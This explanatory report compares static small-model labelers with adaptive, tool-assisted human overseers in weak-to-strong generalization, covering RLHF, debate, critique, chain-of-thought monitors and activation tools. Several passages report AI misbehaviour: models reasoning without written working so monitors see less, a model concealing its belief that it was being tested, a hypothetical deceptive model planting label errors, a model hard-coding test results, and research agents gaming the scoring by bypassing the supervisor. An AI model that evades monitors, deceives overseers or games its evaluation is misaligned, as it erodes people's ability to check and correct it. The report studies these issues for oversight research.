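# Static small-model labelers versus adaptive, tool-assisted human overseers

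## Small models standing in for human overseers

Weak-to-strong generalization is a machine-learning result in which a strong model trained on a weaker supervisor's labels performs better than that supervisor. It matters for AI safety because people may have to supervise systems that know more than they do. Developers steer today's language models largely through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate or compare a model's answers and further training makes the preferred kind of answer more likely. The method depends on raters who can tell a good answer from a bad one. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov et al., 2023) gives the example of an AI assistant that produces a million lines of extremely complicated code. Human reviewers could not reliably judge whether that code follows the user's intentions or is safe to run.

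Human raters already make mistakes on smaller tasks. In *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Casper and colleagues (2023) attribute some of these mistakes to limited time, attention or care, and consider those tractable. They call the rest fundamental, because people can give poor feedback on hard examples even with perfect information and extended time. Mistakes can also be correlated across annotators, in which case adding more annotators does little to remove them.

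This problem is usually called scalable oversight, though the term's meaning has shifted. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei et al., 2016) used it for supervision on a limited budget. Thoroughly checking everything an office-cleaning robot does would be too expensive, so its designers might combine a few evaluations of the true objective with many evaluations of a cheap, imperfect substitute. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun et al., 2022) shifted the emphasis from cost to ability, describing the problem as how to supervise systems that may outperform us on most of the skills a task requires. Other researchers use the term for the remedies. From here on, this report uses it in that narrower sense, to mean methods that strengthen the supervisor, often with AI help, so that it can judge more capable systems. In debate, for example, two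 AI systems argue over an answer before a weaker judge.

Evidence about these methods comes mostly from experiments. Developers increasingly use AI to oversee other AI internally, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), but *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no documented case of a frontier laboratory using scalable oversight protocols in production. The value of the evidence therefore depends heavily on whether the experiments resemble the oversight they are meant to represent.

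### Replacing the human

An experiment that measures how well people supervise a model whose answers they cannot judge still needs someone who knows the right answers. Bowman and colleagues addressed this problem with sandwiching, a method Ajeya Cotra had proposed. Researchers pick a task on which the model is more capable than ordinary participants but less capable than experts. The participants supervise the model without expert help, and then the experts score the result or researchers check it against known answers.

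Burns and colleagues at OpenAI replaced the human supervisor with a small language model and the superhuman system with a much larger one, so the supervisor was still less capable than the system it supervised. OpenAI's plain-language summary, *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2023), presents this setup as a simple analogy for a problem that nobody could study directly at the time.

Small models replaced human overseers for practical reasons. Researchers can use any pair of models, so they can vary the gap between them and do not need an expensive state-of-the-art system. Experiments are quick because they need no human participants. Almost any task with a dataset and a metric is suitable, and the usual datasets include correct answers. Future overseers will not have those answers for the tasks that matter most. The paper acknowledges this and uses correct labels only for scientific and evaluation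 purposes. To limit the temptation to tune their methods to the answers, its authors set aside their largest model and about half of the language tasks during development.

Researchers still use small models in place of human overseers. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), for example, describes a weak model that "stands in for humans" and a strong one that stands in for the much-smarter-than-human models of the future.

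### The pipeline and its score

For the language tasks, the procedure of Burns and colleagues runs as follows.

1. The researchers split a dataset in half, keeping items that share a question or a premise on the same side. They take a small pretrained model, meaning one that has so far only learned to predict text, and fine-tune it on the first half with the correct labels. Fine-tuning is further training on a specific task. This model is the weak supervisor.
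2. The supervisor labels the second half, once. Its labels are probabilities, for instance 0.7 that a proposed answer is right, so they carry its uncertainty as well as its verdict.
3. The researchers fine-tune a larger pretrained model, the student, on those labels. The student gets no correct labels at any point.
4. They fine-tune another copy of the larger model on correct labels. Its score is the strong ceiling, an estimate of what the larger model can do when supervision is perfect.
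5. They score the supervisor, the student and the ceiling model on test items with known answers.

The last step yields the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (student score − supervisor score) / (ceiling score − supervisor score)

Suppose the supervisor gets 60% of the test items right, the student 75%, and the ceiling model 90%. The student gained 15 of a possible 30 points, so the PGR is 0.5. A PGR of 1 means that weak labels worked as well as correct ones. A PGR of 0 means the student did no better than its supervisor, and a negative PGR means it did worse.

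On 100 yes-or-no questions, this supervisor gets 60 right, and a student needs 75 right to reach 0.5. It could get there by correcting 20 of the supervisor's 40 errors while missing 5 of the questions the supervisor got right, which means disagreeing with the supervisor on 25 questions. A student that copied its supervisor perfectly would recover nothing. EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group that repeated the experiment with open models, concludes that weak-to-strong generalization depends on the student not learning to match its supervisor's labels too well.

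Burns and colleagues suggest that a larger student model can depart from its labels in the right direction because pretraining has already given it a good internal representation of the task. The labels then only have to indicate which of the many things it can do is wanted. This hope applies only to finite training, because with unlimited data, a student that simply fits the weak labels should end up imitating them perfectly, including their errors.

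PGR measures how much the student improves on its supervisor, but it doesn't measure how good the supervisor was. A student that scores 75% has a PGR of 0 if its supervisor also scored 75%. This matters when comparing experiments in which one supervisor is better than another.

### What the first experiments found

The 2023 experiments used models from the GPT-4 family that spanned seven orders of magnitude of pretraining compute, and three sorts of task.

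The language tasks were 22 standard datasets on subjects such as ethics, commonsense reasoning and sentiment, all converted to yes-or-no questions. Students beat their supervisors almost everywhere. Even with very weak supervisors they recovered more than 20% of the gap, and the largest students often recovered more than half. A change to the training objective helped further. The authors added a term that rewards the student for standing by its own predictions, which amounts to training it on a mixture:

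target = (1 − α) × weak label + α × the student's own prediction, rounded to yes or no

The weight α rises early in training to a maximum of 0.75 for the largest students. Training this way raised the median PGR from about 25% to nearly 80% with the smallest supervisor and the largest student. The supervisor's labels were the same in both cases, so the whole improvement came from how the student was trained.

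Results were less encouraging on chess puzzles, where the models had to find the best move. PGR was close to zero with the smallest supervisors and exceeded 40% only when supervisor and student were close in size. For a given supervisor, larger students recovered a smaller share of the gap, although using chains of successively larger models reduced this problem.

Reward modeling produced the poorest results. In RLHF, a reward model predicts which of two responses a person would prefer, so this task is the closest of the three to how developers align their products. Students usually recovered about 10% of the gap and almost never more than 20%. An extra round of training on the text of the responses, without the preferences, added about 10 to 20 percentage points. The paper concludes from its results as a whole that naive RLHF will probably scale poorly to superhuman models without further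 work. The evidence for this prediction about human raters comes from small models used in their place.

Those models are now old, but researchers still use the arrangement. EleutherAI used a 0.5-billion-parameter model to supervise an 8-billion-parameter one and found positive PGR on 21 language datasets, after excluding four on which every model was nearly perfect. The confidence term beat ordinary training on 16 of the 21, but that pattern is too weak to count as a reliable gain at that scale. In the 2026 study *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues also used a 0.5-billion-parameter supervisor, with a 4-billion-parameter student. AI agents in that study raised PGR on a chat dataset from 0.23 to 0.97.

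### A fixed function and a working overseer

In all of these experiments the supervisor is a static labeler: a function w(x) that the researchers fix before they train the student. The item x is the only input. In the language tasks, x is a question with a proposed answer and w(x) is the probability that the answer is correct. In chess, x is the sequence of moves so far and w(x) is the next move that the small model rates most likely. In reward modeling, x is a dialogue d with two candidate responses, c₁ and c₂. The small model gives each response a score r, and the label is

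w(d, c₁, c₂) = σ(r(d, c₂) − r(d, c₁))

where σ is the sigmoid function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. In each case an item gets the same label whoever the student is and whatever the supervisor labeled before.

Unlike a static small-model labeler, a person who oversees an AI system can adapt, so their judgment is better written as H(x, e, a, h).

- The item x is the answer, program or action under judgment, just as it is for the static labeler.
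- The effort and tool output e covers the time the overseer spends and whatever searches, calculations or test runs turn up.
- The AI's contribution a is anything an AI system shows or says to the overseer about the item, from an honest critique to a misleading argument.
- The history h contains earlier items, the verdicts on them, and any news about which verdicts turned out to be wrong.

A human overseer can also choose which inputs to examine, and may spend hours on a single suspicious function in the code. In the standard pipeline, the dataset split determines which items get a label.

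Formally, w is the special case of H in which e, a and h never change and someone else picks the items. It could still be a good model of a person. If a reviewer's verdicts hardly changed with another hour of work or a critique from an AI assistant, holding those arguments fixed would affect the experiment little. We need to measure how much human judgments vary with each argument, and in which direction, one argument at a time.

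Unlike the other arguments, a may come from the student itself or a closely related system, and training changes that system's output. The set of items that w gets wrong is fixed before the student's training begins, and the student can't change it. Under H, the label errors can depend partly on the student. A helpful system could remove many of them, while a deceptive one could put errors where they suit it. Burns and colleagues set deception aside by assuming, in their alignment plan, that pretrained base models have no long-term goals and so are not deceptive from the start.

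The contrast is slightly less sharp in reward modeling, where each item contains text that an AI system may have written. A polished but wrong response could mislead the small model as it might mislead a person. But the responses were in the dataset before the experiment began, so no system wrote them with this supervisor in mind, and no system can reply to an objection or try a different approach when the first one fails.

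An adaptive overseer's labels can also be fixed before the student starts training. Jan Leike, one of the paper's authors, wrote in *Combining weak-to-strong generalization with scalable oversight* that "eventually we want to use supervision from humans". He sketched a process in which people with AI assistance would compare pairs of responses or judge debates between AI systems, and a strong model would then learn to generalize from the finished dataset. That dataset would be as fixed as one labeled by a small model, but the labels would be produced differently, so the errors would fall in different places. A small model might imitate such a dataset quite well if researchers could match its mistakes to those of assisted humans. Matching overall accuracy would not be enough, because how much a student gains depends on the supervisor's error structure as well as its error rate.

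### The disanalogies the authors named

Burns and colleagues single out two limits of their analogy. They call the first imitation saliency. Future models will probably be very good at predicting what humans think and say, because they learn from human writing. A superhuman student might therefore easily reproduce its human supervisors' judgments, including their mistakes. The students in the experiments had no comparable training in imitating small language models, and the larger ones reproduced their supervisors' errors less often than the smaller ones did. Burns and colleagues warn that their results may therefore overstate how well future models would generalize from human supervision.

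The other is pretraining leakage. Much of the student's work required human-level skill at familiar tasks, and its pretraining text probably contained examples of such skill. Superhuman knowledge might not appear in any text, which could make it harder to draw out. Leakage would therefore also make the results overly optimistic. An experiment on images partly tests this. AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, supervised a classifier built on DINO, a family of vision models that learn from images without labels. AlexNet scored 56.6%, the larger of two students 64.2% and its ceiling 74.9%, for a PGR of 41.5%. So leakage cannot explain the whole effect, though one image task is weak evidence of how much it contributes to the language results.

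"Weak-to-Strong Generalization" does not include the supervisor's inability to change among the two disanalogies it lists, but the list was not meant to be complete. The paper says that small models may make different kinds of errors from humans, calls on other researchers to look for further disanalogies, and proposes a check in which third-grade children would supervise the strongest available models. That check would use human supervisors, but it would not by itself give them tools, AI assistance or a say in what to examine.

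The paper treats those abilities as part of scalable oversight, in which the weak supervisor interacts with the strong model to produce better labels. It describes such methods as complementary to its own approach. Ansh Radhakrishnan draws a similar distinction in *Scalable oversight and weak to strong generalization*. Scalable oversight strengthens the supervisor, while weak-to-strong generalization tries to get the right behavior out of a student whose supervisor stays weak. There was also a practical obstacle to combining the two. A supervisor at the level of GPT-2 is far enough below GPT-4 to make the generalization results interesting, but it is much too weak to serve as a judge or questioner. The 2023 supervisors were therefore passive partly because they were so small.

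The forum post *Is weak to strong generalization an alignment technique* disputes this division. It points out that the original paper introduced its setup as an analogy for humans supervising superhuman models, which is the same problem as scalable oversight. On that view, weak-to-strong generalization is a model of the problem, and calling it an alternative to scalable oversight methods is a category mistake.

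The paper supports both readings. For testing training methods, a frozen labeler is sound experimental practice, because holding the labels constant shows what a change such as the confidence term contributes, and a supervisor that improved halfway through would confound the result. For forecasting how well people will oversee stronger AI, the frozen labeler needs a defense that the paper does not supply. The conclusion about RLHF is better supported than most such forecasts, because it concerns naive supervision, and a hurried rater who clicks on the better of two responses is fairly close to w(x). The 2023 results alone become less informative as oversight moves from that rater toward a team with time, software and AI assistants.

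An experiment is a pessimistic proxy if it makes oversight look less effective than it would be with real overseers, and an optimistic proxy if it makes oversight look more effective. The two disanalogies named in the paper both make the proxy more optimistic. The missing arguments of H have mixed effects. A labeler that cannot look anything up makes oversight look less effective, but unlike a person, the same labeler cannot be talked out of a correct answer, which makes oversight look more effective.

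## More time and better tools for hard cases

A person reviewing an AI system's work can approve an obviously correct answer in seconds and spend an afternoon on a suspicious one. If they still can't decide, they can withhold a verdict or escalate the item to a specialist. In the notation H(x, e, a, h), these choices set e. A static labeler runs once on each item, so it can't use time saved on easy items to examine hard ones.

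### Where the time goes

An invented example shows how much the allocation of time can affect accuracy. A reviewer has 500 minutes to mark 100 answers as right or wrong, of which 60 are easy to judge and 40 are hard. The reviewer first spends two minutes on each answer and correctly judges 95% of the easy ones (57) and 55% of the hard ones (22), for 79% overall. The remaining 300 minutes go to the hard answers, at seven and a half minutes each. If accuracy on the hard answers rises to 75% (30 of 40), overall accuracy rises to 87%.

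Most of that gain depends on knowing which answers are hard. If the reviewer picked 40 answers at random for a second look, only about 16 would be hard. Assuming a second look does nothing for the easy ones, the total would reach about 82%. People can use signs of difficulty, such as an unfamiliar subject or two answers that both seem plausible. These signs can be misleading, and the three easy answers the reviewer misjudged stay wrong because nobody returns to them.

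The extra effort changes how the reviewer's mistakes are distributed as well as how many there are. The quick pass leaves 21 mistakes, 18 of them on hard answers, and the second look removes eight of those 18, leaving 13 in total. A small model with 87% accuracy would make the same number of mistakes as the careful reviewer, but might make them on quite different answers.

Abstaining and escalating are useful when more time would not settle the matter. A reviewer who abstains on all 40 hard answers issues only 60 verdicts, 95% of them correct. Escalation can provide verdicts on the other 40 if someone more competent is available, but there may be no such person when people supervise a system that knows more than any of them.

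### When knowledge is missing

Suppose the reviewer in the example doesn't know the subject, and the hard answers stay at 55% after the second look. The total is still 79%, despite the extra 300 minutes. Casper and colleagues distinguish tractable from fundamental rater errors, and more time can remove only the tractable ones.

The GPQA benchmark comes close to this situation. Domain experts wrote its 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, and designed them to be hard to answer with a search engine. According to the summary in *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), highly skilled non-experts with unrestricted web access spent more than 30 minutes per question on average and got 34% right. Guessing among four options yields 25%. People who held or were pursuing a PhD in the relevant field got 65%, or 74% after discounting questions on which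 they later recognized their own mistakes. The non-experts' margin over chance was therefore less than a quarter of the experts', even with the time and web access they had.

The GPQA results are strong evidence that search cannot replace expertise on questions of this kind, but weaker evidence about oversight in general. GPQA's writers tried to write questions that search couldn't answer, so the results don't measure how often search fails on ordinary work. The results also don't include a comparison with the same people answering without the web or in two minutes, so we can't tell how much the half hour added. Finally, the non-experts had to find the answer themselves, whereas an overseer usually has a proposed answer to check, which is sometimes much easier.

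GPQA Diamond, the harder subset that AI developers often use, is even less suitable for estimating how much extra time helps. It contains the 198 questions that both expert annotators answered correctly and most non-experts got wrong, so non-experts do badly on it by design. It is still useful as a set of questions on which a diligent layperson with a browser would probably be a poor supervisor. A researcher who wanted a small model to imitate that person could start by checking whether the model fails on the same questions.

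### Tools that bring in outside evidence

Web search helps when someone has already published the missing fact and the reviewer can recognize it. Other tools depend less on the reviewer's knowledge.

Running code is the most familiar of these tools. To check a program, a reviewer chooses an input, works out what the output should be, runs the program and compares. A mismatch means the program is faulty, provided the reviewer worked out the expected output correctly, while a match means only that the program handles that input. Much of the method's power comes from using each result to choose the next input. After an odd result on an empty file, for example, the reviewer might try a file with one line, and after a slow response, a large file.

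Formal proof checkers let a reviewer accept a proof that they could not have followed. A human or AI writes the proof in a precise language such as Lean, and a program verifies that every step follows from earlier steps by the permitted rules. The reviewer still has to read the statement of the theorem and its definitions, because a valid proof of the wrong statement also passes the check. The same approach works for software if someone has formally specified what the software must do. But much of what overseers judge, such as whether a research plan is sensible, has no formal statement to prove.

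Such tools make some hard items easy but don't help with others. After a reviewer has tested the code and checked the proofs, the remaining mistakes will tend to be on items where no tool helps. There is no reason to expect the errors of a small model that reads only the text to follow the same pattern. Researchers could make the two error patterns more similar by running a fixed set of tests on every item and adding the results to x before the small model labels it. The labeler would still be static but would share some of the reviewer's evidence, though it could not choose a second test based on the result of the first.

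### Tools that look at the system itself

An overseer can also examine how an AI system arrived at its answer. Many language models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they respond. If a model writes that it will hard-code the expected test results, a reader learns something that the finished program might not reveal. In practice the reader is often another AI model, called a monitor, that reviews the first model's reasoning and actions. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) recommended investing in this kind of monitoring but warned that it misses some misbehavior and might not last.

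The warning was justified. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, published by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) in December 2026, reports that several properties that monitoring depends on are weakening. The accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than the institute had anticipated.

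One of those properties is that models need to write to solve hard problems. The institute measured the difficulty of mathematics problems by how long a strong competition student would take to solve them. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, says that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems worth about 40 minutes of such a student's time without any written working, compared with about six minutes for earlier models. When a model can do that much without writing, the overseer has less to read and can't take the absence of written working as a sign that the task was simple.

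OpenAI researchers expect models to become harder to monitor through their written reasoning as developers scale them up, for reasons that will be hard to avoid. Their paper, *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), examines two indicators that they call imperfect: how well a model reasons without writing, and how well it can control what its written reasoning contains. Models that predict text better after pretraining also reason better without writing, and some architecture changes improve this ability. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can increase a model's control over its written reasoning.

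This has led researchers to study a model's activations, the lists of numbers it computes internally while processing text. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a way to translate activations into sentences using two copies of the model under study. The first copy turns an activation h into a text description. The second sees only the description and estimates the original activation as ĥ. Reinforcement learning trains the pair to make ĥ as close to h as possible, so the description has to carry much of the information in h.

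The researchers point out that that objective does not explicitly reward faithful or even readable descriptions. A false sentence could still help the second copy reconstruct the activation. Even so, the descriptions became more informative during training on all three models tested. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the descriptions showed cases in which the model believed it was being tested but did not say so, and the researchers corroborated the audit findings with independent methods. AI agents with the tool also outperformed baselines on a benchmark that involves investigating a deliberately misaligned model.

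In December 2026 Anthropic's interpretability team said it had shifted its priorities toward safety uses of this kind. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) gives as one motive the decline of written reasoning, which makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy tools that inspect activations directly. Lindsey also mentions that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning. An overseer can use translated activations to decide what to examine more closely, but a reassuring description doesn't prove that nothing is wrong, because a false description can survive the training described above.

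A test run produces evidence that the AI system cannot easily influence. The system produces its own reasoning and activations, and training can change both. In the notation, written reasoning belongs partly to a, the AI's contribution, even when the overseer uses it as a tool. The small models in the standard pipeline receive neither the reasoning nor the activations.

### Nine research agents and a fixed supervisor

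In Anthropic's April 2026 study of automated research, nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 worked on weak-to-strong generalization. They looked for better ways to train the student on a weak supervisor's labels, but the supervisor stayed the same throughout.

Each agent worked in its own sandbox, an isolated computing environment from which the researchers had removed all correct labels. The agents posted findings to a shared forum and could reuse one another's code. They submitted predictions to a remote server, which returned a PGR. Each agent also received a different, deliberately vague starting point, such as a suggestion to reweight the training data. Agents without distinct starting points soon settled on similar ideas and made much less progress, though they still reached nearly three times the human baseline. The agents also did worse when the researchers prescribed a detailed workflow.

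For that baseline, two of the human authors had spent seven days tuning four existing methods on a chat-preference dataset, where the task is to predict which of two responses is better. One method trained the student only on confident weak labels, and another trained it to write critiques for the weak supervisor. Their best result was a PGR of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 after five further days, using 800 agent-hours in total and about $18,000.

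All five methods that Wen and colleagues describe in detail involve some judgment about which weak labels to trust. One, with a PGR of 0.78, estimates how the supervisor's error rate varies with features of each item, such as whether the untrained student's prediction matches the label. It combines that estimate with the student's own prediction to produce a corrected label, trains the student, and repeats. Another, with a PGR of 0.75, keeps the half of the labels that best fit how the student already groups the items. All five methods get more out of fixed labels, but none gives the supervisor new information.

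The 0.97 needs careful interpretation because, although the agents never saw the correct labels, they could submit as often as they liked and learn each time how close they were. Someone supervising a superhuman system would not have that feedback. The tests on other tasks are more informative because the researchers allowed new settings for the agents' methods but no new components. The best method achieved a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code, which was still double the human baseline. The second method reached 0.75 on mathematics but made performance worse on code. It relies heavily on the untrained student's own guesses, which were much weaker on code.

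A trial on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system produced a gain of half a percentage point, which was not statistically significant. Anthropic's summary calls the method tested the agents' most effective, but the technical post identifies it as the label-correcting method, which had a PGR of 0.78. The trial therefore seems to provide little evidence about whether the 0.97 result would hold at scale. Wen and colleagues suspect that they failed to get a clear enough preference from the larger model, since they tried only a one-token choice between two responses. Their test of a single idea with a simple score is too limited to dismiss the approach, but the result does rule out quoting 0.97 as what such methods achieve in practice.

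Some agents also bypassed the supervisor. On the mathematics task, one found that the most common answer to a problem was usually correct and told the student always to choose it. On the coding task, where the student had to predict whether a program was correct, one agent found it could get the answer by running the program against some tests. The researchers disqualified both entries.

The ban on running code was justified by what the experiment was meant to measure. A method that ignores the weak labels reveals nothing about learning from them, and it would fail on tasks that have no tests to run. But human code reviewers normally run the code, and one who declined to would look negligent. This is an inference from ordinary practice, not a finding of the study. The experiment's rules therefore excluded a basic tool of human oversight. That may be realistic for a million-line program whose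 important failures no available test would trigger. For the programming exercises in the dataset, it made the supervisor weaker than a competent human with a computer.

### Filtering the labels

A static labeler cannot work longer on a hard item, but researchers can stop the student from learning from it. The simplest way is to keep only the labels the supervisor is most confident in, which are those furthest from 0.5. A label of 0.97 or 0.03 is confident, and a label of 0.55 is not. This does not filter out items where the small model is confidently wrong.

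In *Trust Functions*, Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026) therefore train a small network to predict whether the supervisor's answer is correct from the supervisor's activation at the last word fragment of that answer. This training requires some correct labels, which come from a different dataset. For general-knowledge questions, they trained the network on one multiple-choice benchmark and applied it to five others. The student then learns only from the answers with the highest trust scores. For comparison, other copies of the student learn from the same number of randomly selected weak labels or correct labels.

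| Task, supervisor → student | Supervisor | Student before training | Random weak labels | Trusted weak labels | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge, Qwen 0.6B → 14B | 52.6 | 79.4 | 86.0 | 87.1 | 87.0 |
| Competition mathematics, Qwen 1.7B → 8B | 4.3 | 18.9 | 26.0 | 26.6 | 27.4 |
| Chess puzzles, Qwen 0.6B → 14B | 6.9 | 0.0 | 38.1 | 44.1 | 39.9 |
| Chess puzzles, OLMo 1B → 13B | 28.5 | 0.0 | 38.3 | 41.5 | 54.5 |

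With Qwen models, students trained on trusted labels scored close to those trained on correct labels, and sometimes higher on chess. With OLMo models, they scored 13 percentage points lower on chess. Filtering by confidence was less dependable. On general knowledge, the 14-billion-parameter student scored 85.7% with this method, slightly less than with random selection.

Uzunoğlu and colleagues report these results as "recovery", which measures progress from the student's score before training rather than from the supervisor's score, as PGR does. In the first row, random weak labels have a recovery of 87% and trusted labels 101%. The corresponding PGRs would be 0.97 and 1.00, and the student would have had a PGR of 0.78 before training. Because the student starts so far ahead of its supervisor, PGR would have made most of the filter's benefit hard to see.

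The trust scores favor easy items. On chess, where every puzzle has a difficulty rating, the filter shifted the training set toward lower-rated puzzles. To test whether that explained the gains, the researchers selected random puzzles with the same mix of ratings. This selection reproduced most of the improvement for a 1.7-billion-parameter student. For the 14-billion-parameter student, it did worse than ordinary random selection, so the filter's gain there must have come from something other than easier puzzles. The filter carries over to new datasets of the same kind but degrades when the format changes, for example from multiple-choice questions to chess.

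A filter's owner also has to decide how much to discard. Uzunoğlu and colleagues propose checking a small sample with correct labels. For a trust threshold θ, let r(θ) be the share of wrong labels among the n(θ) sampled items that score above it. An upper bound on the true share of wrong labels is

U(θ) = r(θ) + √(log(1/δ) / 2n(θ))

and for any single threshold fixed in advance, the bound holds with probability at least 1 − δ. The user picks the lowest threshold at which U(θ) stays under an acceptable error rate. In their demonstration, keeping the bound under 10% meant retaining only 16.1% of the items.

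Lang, Huang and Li (2026), in *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, keep all the items and replace some of the labels. They train a classifier to estimate the probability that the student can already answer a question correctly. If the estimate is above 0.8, the student learns from its own answer, and the weak supervisor's label is not used directly. Below 0.8, the student learns from the supervisor's label, adjusted slightly toward the labels of similar questions. The table shows the PGR with a 14-billion-parameter student.

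| Dataset | GPT-2 supervisor, ordinary training | GPT-2 supervisor, selective | 1.8B supervisor, ordinary training | 1.8B supervisor, selective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ (science questions) | 0.46 | 0.65 | 0.45 | 0.71 |
| BoolQ (yes-or-no reading questions) | 0.04 | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.41 |
| CosmosQA (commonsense reading) | 0.21 | 0.35 | 0.21 | 0.45 |

The selector does well on material that resembles its training data and poorly on harder material. Lang and colleagues trained it on science exam questions and measured how well it separated questions the student could answer from those it could not, on a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. It scored 89 on SciQ and 48 on GSM8K, a set of math word problems. Even a selector trained on GSM8K itself reached only 69. A human equivalent would be a supervisor who defers to the AI whenever it seems to know the subject. That can be sensible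 with an honest and well-understood system, but the supervisor has not checked the AI's work.

### Discarding an item and investigating it

In the example of the 100 answers, a perfect filter for difficulty would keep the 60 easy ones and discard the other 40. The student would get 57 correct labels and three wrong ones, an accuracy of 95%. The reviewer who investigates labels all 100 answers with 87% accuracy. That set is noisier, but it contains 30 correct verdicts on hard answers, including eight where the quick pass was wrong and filtering could only have removed the label, not corrected it.

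For training, the difference may be smaller than it looks. If Burns and colleagues are right that labels mainly indicate which of a student's existing abilities the developer wants, a clean set of easy examples could be enough. The chess and general-knowledge results above fit that view, and a developer might reasonably prefer 60 clean labels to 100 noisier ones. The risk is that two kinds of behavior can look the same on easy items but differ on hard ones. For example, a student that gives true answers and one that gives answers a hurried reviewer would accept could get identical labels on the 60 easy items. Only labels on the hard answers, which the filter has removed, could distinguish the two students.

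Researchers could represent investigation more closely with two frozen models. The small one would label every item and pass those it was uncertain about to the larger one. The combined labeler would still be a fixed function of x, and it would capture the reviewer's decision to spend more effort on some items than on others. However, a larger model is a crude substitute for an hour's work, because it brings broader knowledge to every item it sees, while a human investigator may learn one decisive fact about one program.

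Oversight also involves decisions about particular actions, where hard cases can't be filtered out as they can from a dataset. A company deciding whether to run a program an AI has written can refuse and lose its benefits, or pay somebody to find out whether it is safe.

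## Help from AI: critique, debate and decomposition

Extra time and a search engine do little to help an overseer who doesn't know the subject. The overseer can also ask an AI system for help, perhaps the same system whose work they are judging. In the notation H(x, e, a, h), a stands for this help. Critique, debate and decomposition all assume that someone who cannot judge a whole piece of work may still be able to judge one well-chosen fact about it.

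### Making a large question small

In critique, an AI system reads the work and reports a specific flaw, such as a function in a long program that returns the wrong value for a certain input. The overseer can check this claim by running the function on that input, instead of searching the program for mistakes. If the critic reports nothing, the overseer learns much less, because the program may be sound or the critic may have missed a flaw or withheld it.

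Debate adds an opponent with a reason to expose a bad argument. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes how this could work for code. One AI system writes a large change to a program, and a second reviews it and claims that a function returns an incorrect value. The first system defends the function by tracing it step by step. The second picks out the step that calls a library, a package of ready-made code, and disputes what the library does. The first cites the library's documentation, and the second answers that the live system runs a different version. A human judge can look up the version without understanding the rest of the program.

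*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed the method and illustrated it with the choice of a vacation. One debater recommends Alaska and the other Bali, which sounds warmer. The first objects that the traveler's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. A judge who stopped after any of these statements might have been confident and wrong. The debate ends when one side has nothing left to say that it expects would change the judge's mind. It stays short because each debater pursues only its most promising line, so most of what anyone could say about Alaska and Bali never comes up.

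Decomposition splits a task into parts small enough to check. In a debate, an opponent picks which part the judge should examine. Without an opponent, the overseer has to check every part, or a sample, and combine the verdicts. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) proposes a cooperative alternative to adversarial debate. It reduces a complex disagreement to a simpler point that a weaker judge can verify.

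### What an ideal debate could settle

Irving and colleagues support their proposal with an analogy from complexity theory, the study of how much computation different problems require. They replace the human judge with an algorithm, J, that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. J therefore has limited time, while the debaters have unlimited computing power, and which questions J can settle depends on what the debaters supply.

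- With only the question q, J has to work out J(q) alone. It can settle the problems in the class P, which are those that a polynomial-time algorithm can solve.
- With one argument s₁ from an AI system, J can settle problems in NP, where every "yes" answer has a proof that is quick to check. Filling in a very large sudoku grid may be hard, but checking a completed one is easy. In symbols, the answer is yes if ∃s₁ J(q, s₁), meaning that some argument convinces the judge.
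- With a reply s₂ from an opponent, the condition becomes ∃s₁ ∀s₂ J(q, s₁, s₂). Some argument has to convince the judge whatever the opponent says in response.
- With more rounds, up to a polynomial number, optimal debate reaches PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. PSPACE includes perfect play in board games of limited length.

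A static labeler corresponds to J(q) because it sees no argument for or against the answer it labels, unless the answer contains its own proof, as a completed sudoku does.

Irving and colleagues use prime numbers to show how a debate can help a judge settle a question the judge couldn't check directly. Suppose Alice claims there are 170 primes below 1,000, when the true number is 168. The judge can test whether a single number is prime but has no time to test them all. Alice must say how many of her primes are below 500 and how many are above. The correct figures are 95 and 73, so at least one of hers is wrong, and her opponent Bob points to it. Alice then has to split that half in the same way, and after about ten rounds they disagree about a single number, which the judge tests. The judge only has to add up Alice's figures and test that one number. If Alice had given the true count, Bob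 would have had no winning reply.

A later theoretical result suggests that debate could require very little human attention. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) proves that, for any problem a debate can decide, the judge needs only O(log n) queries, where n is the size of the problem. That number grows by at most a roughly fixed amount each time n doubles.

All of this assumes optimal play. If Bob cannot tell which of Alice's figures is wrong, the false count goes uncorrected. The judge must also be reliable on the final small step, which for a human may be a point of contract law rather than a test of whether 613 is prime. The evidence that debaters reveal must be genuine too. Debate cannot help a judge decide how a coin landed if the judge never sees the coin. Irving and colleagues call their complexity results analogies and do not expect machine learning to achieve all of PSPACE.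 Their central claim is that lying in a debate is harder than refuting a lie, and they treat whether this holds in any given setting as an empirical question.

### Arguments in which nobody can find the flaw

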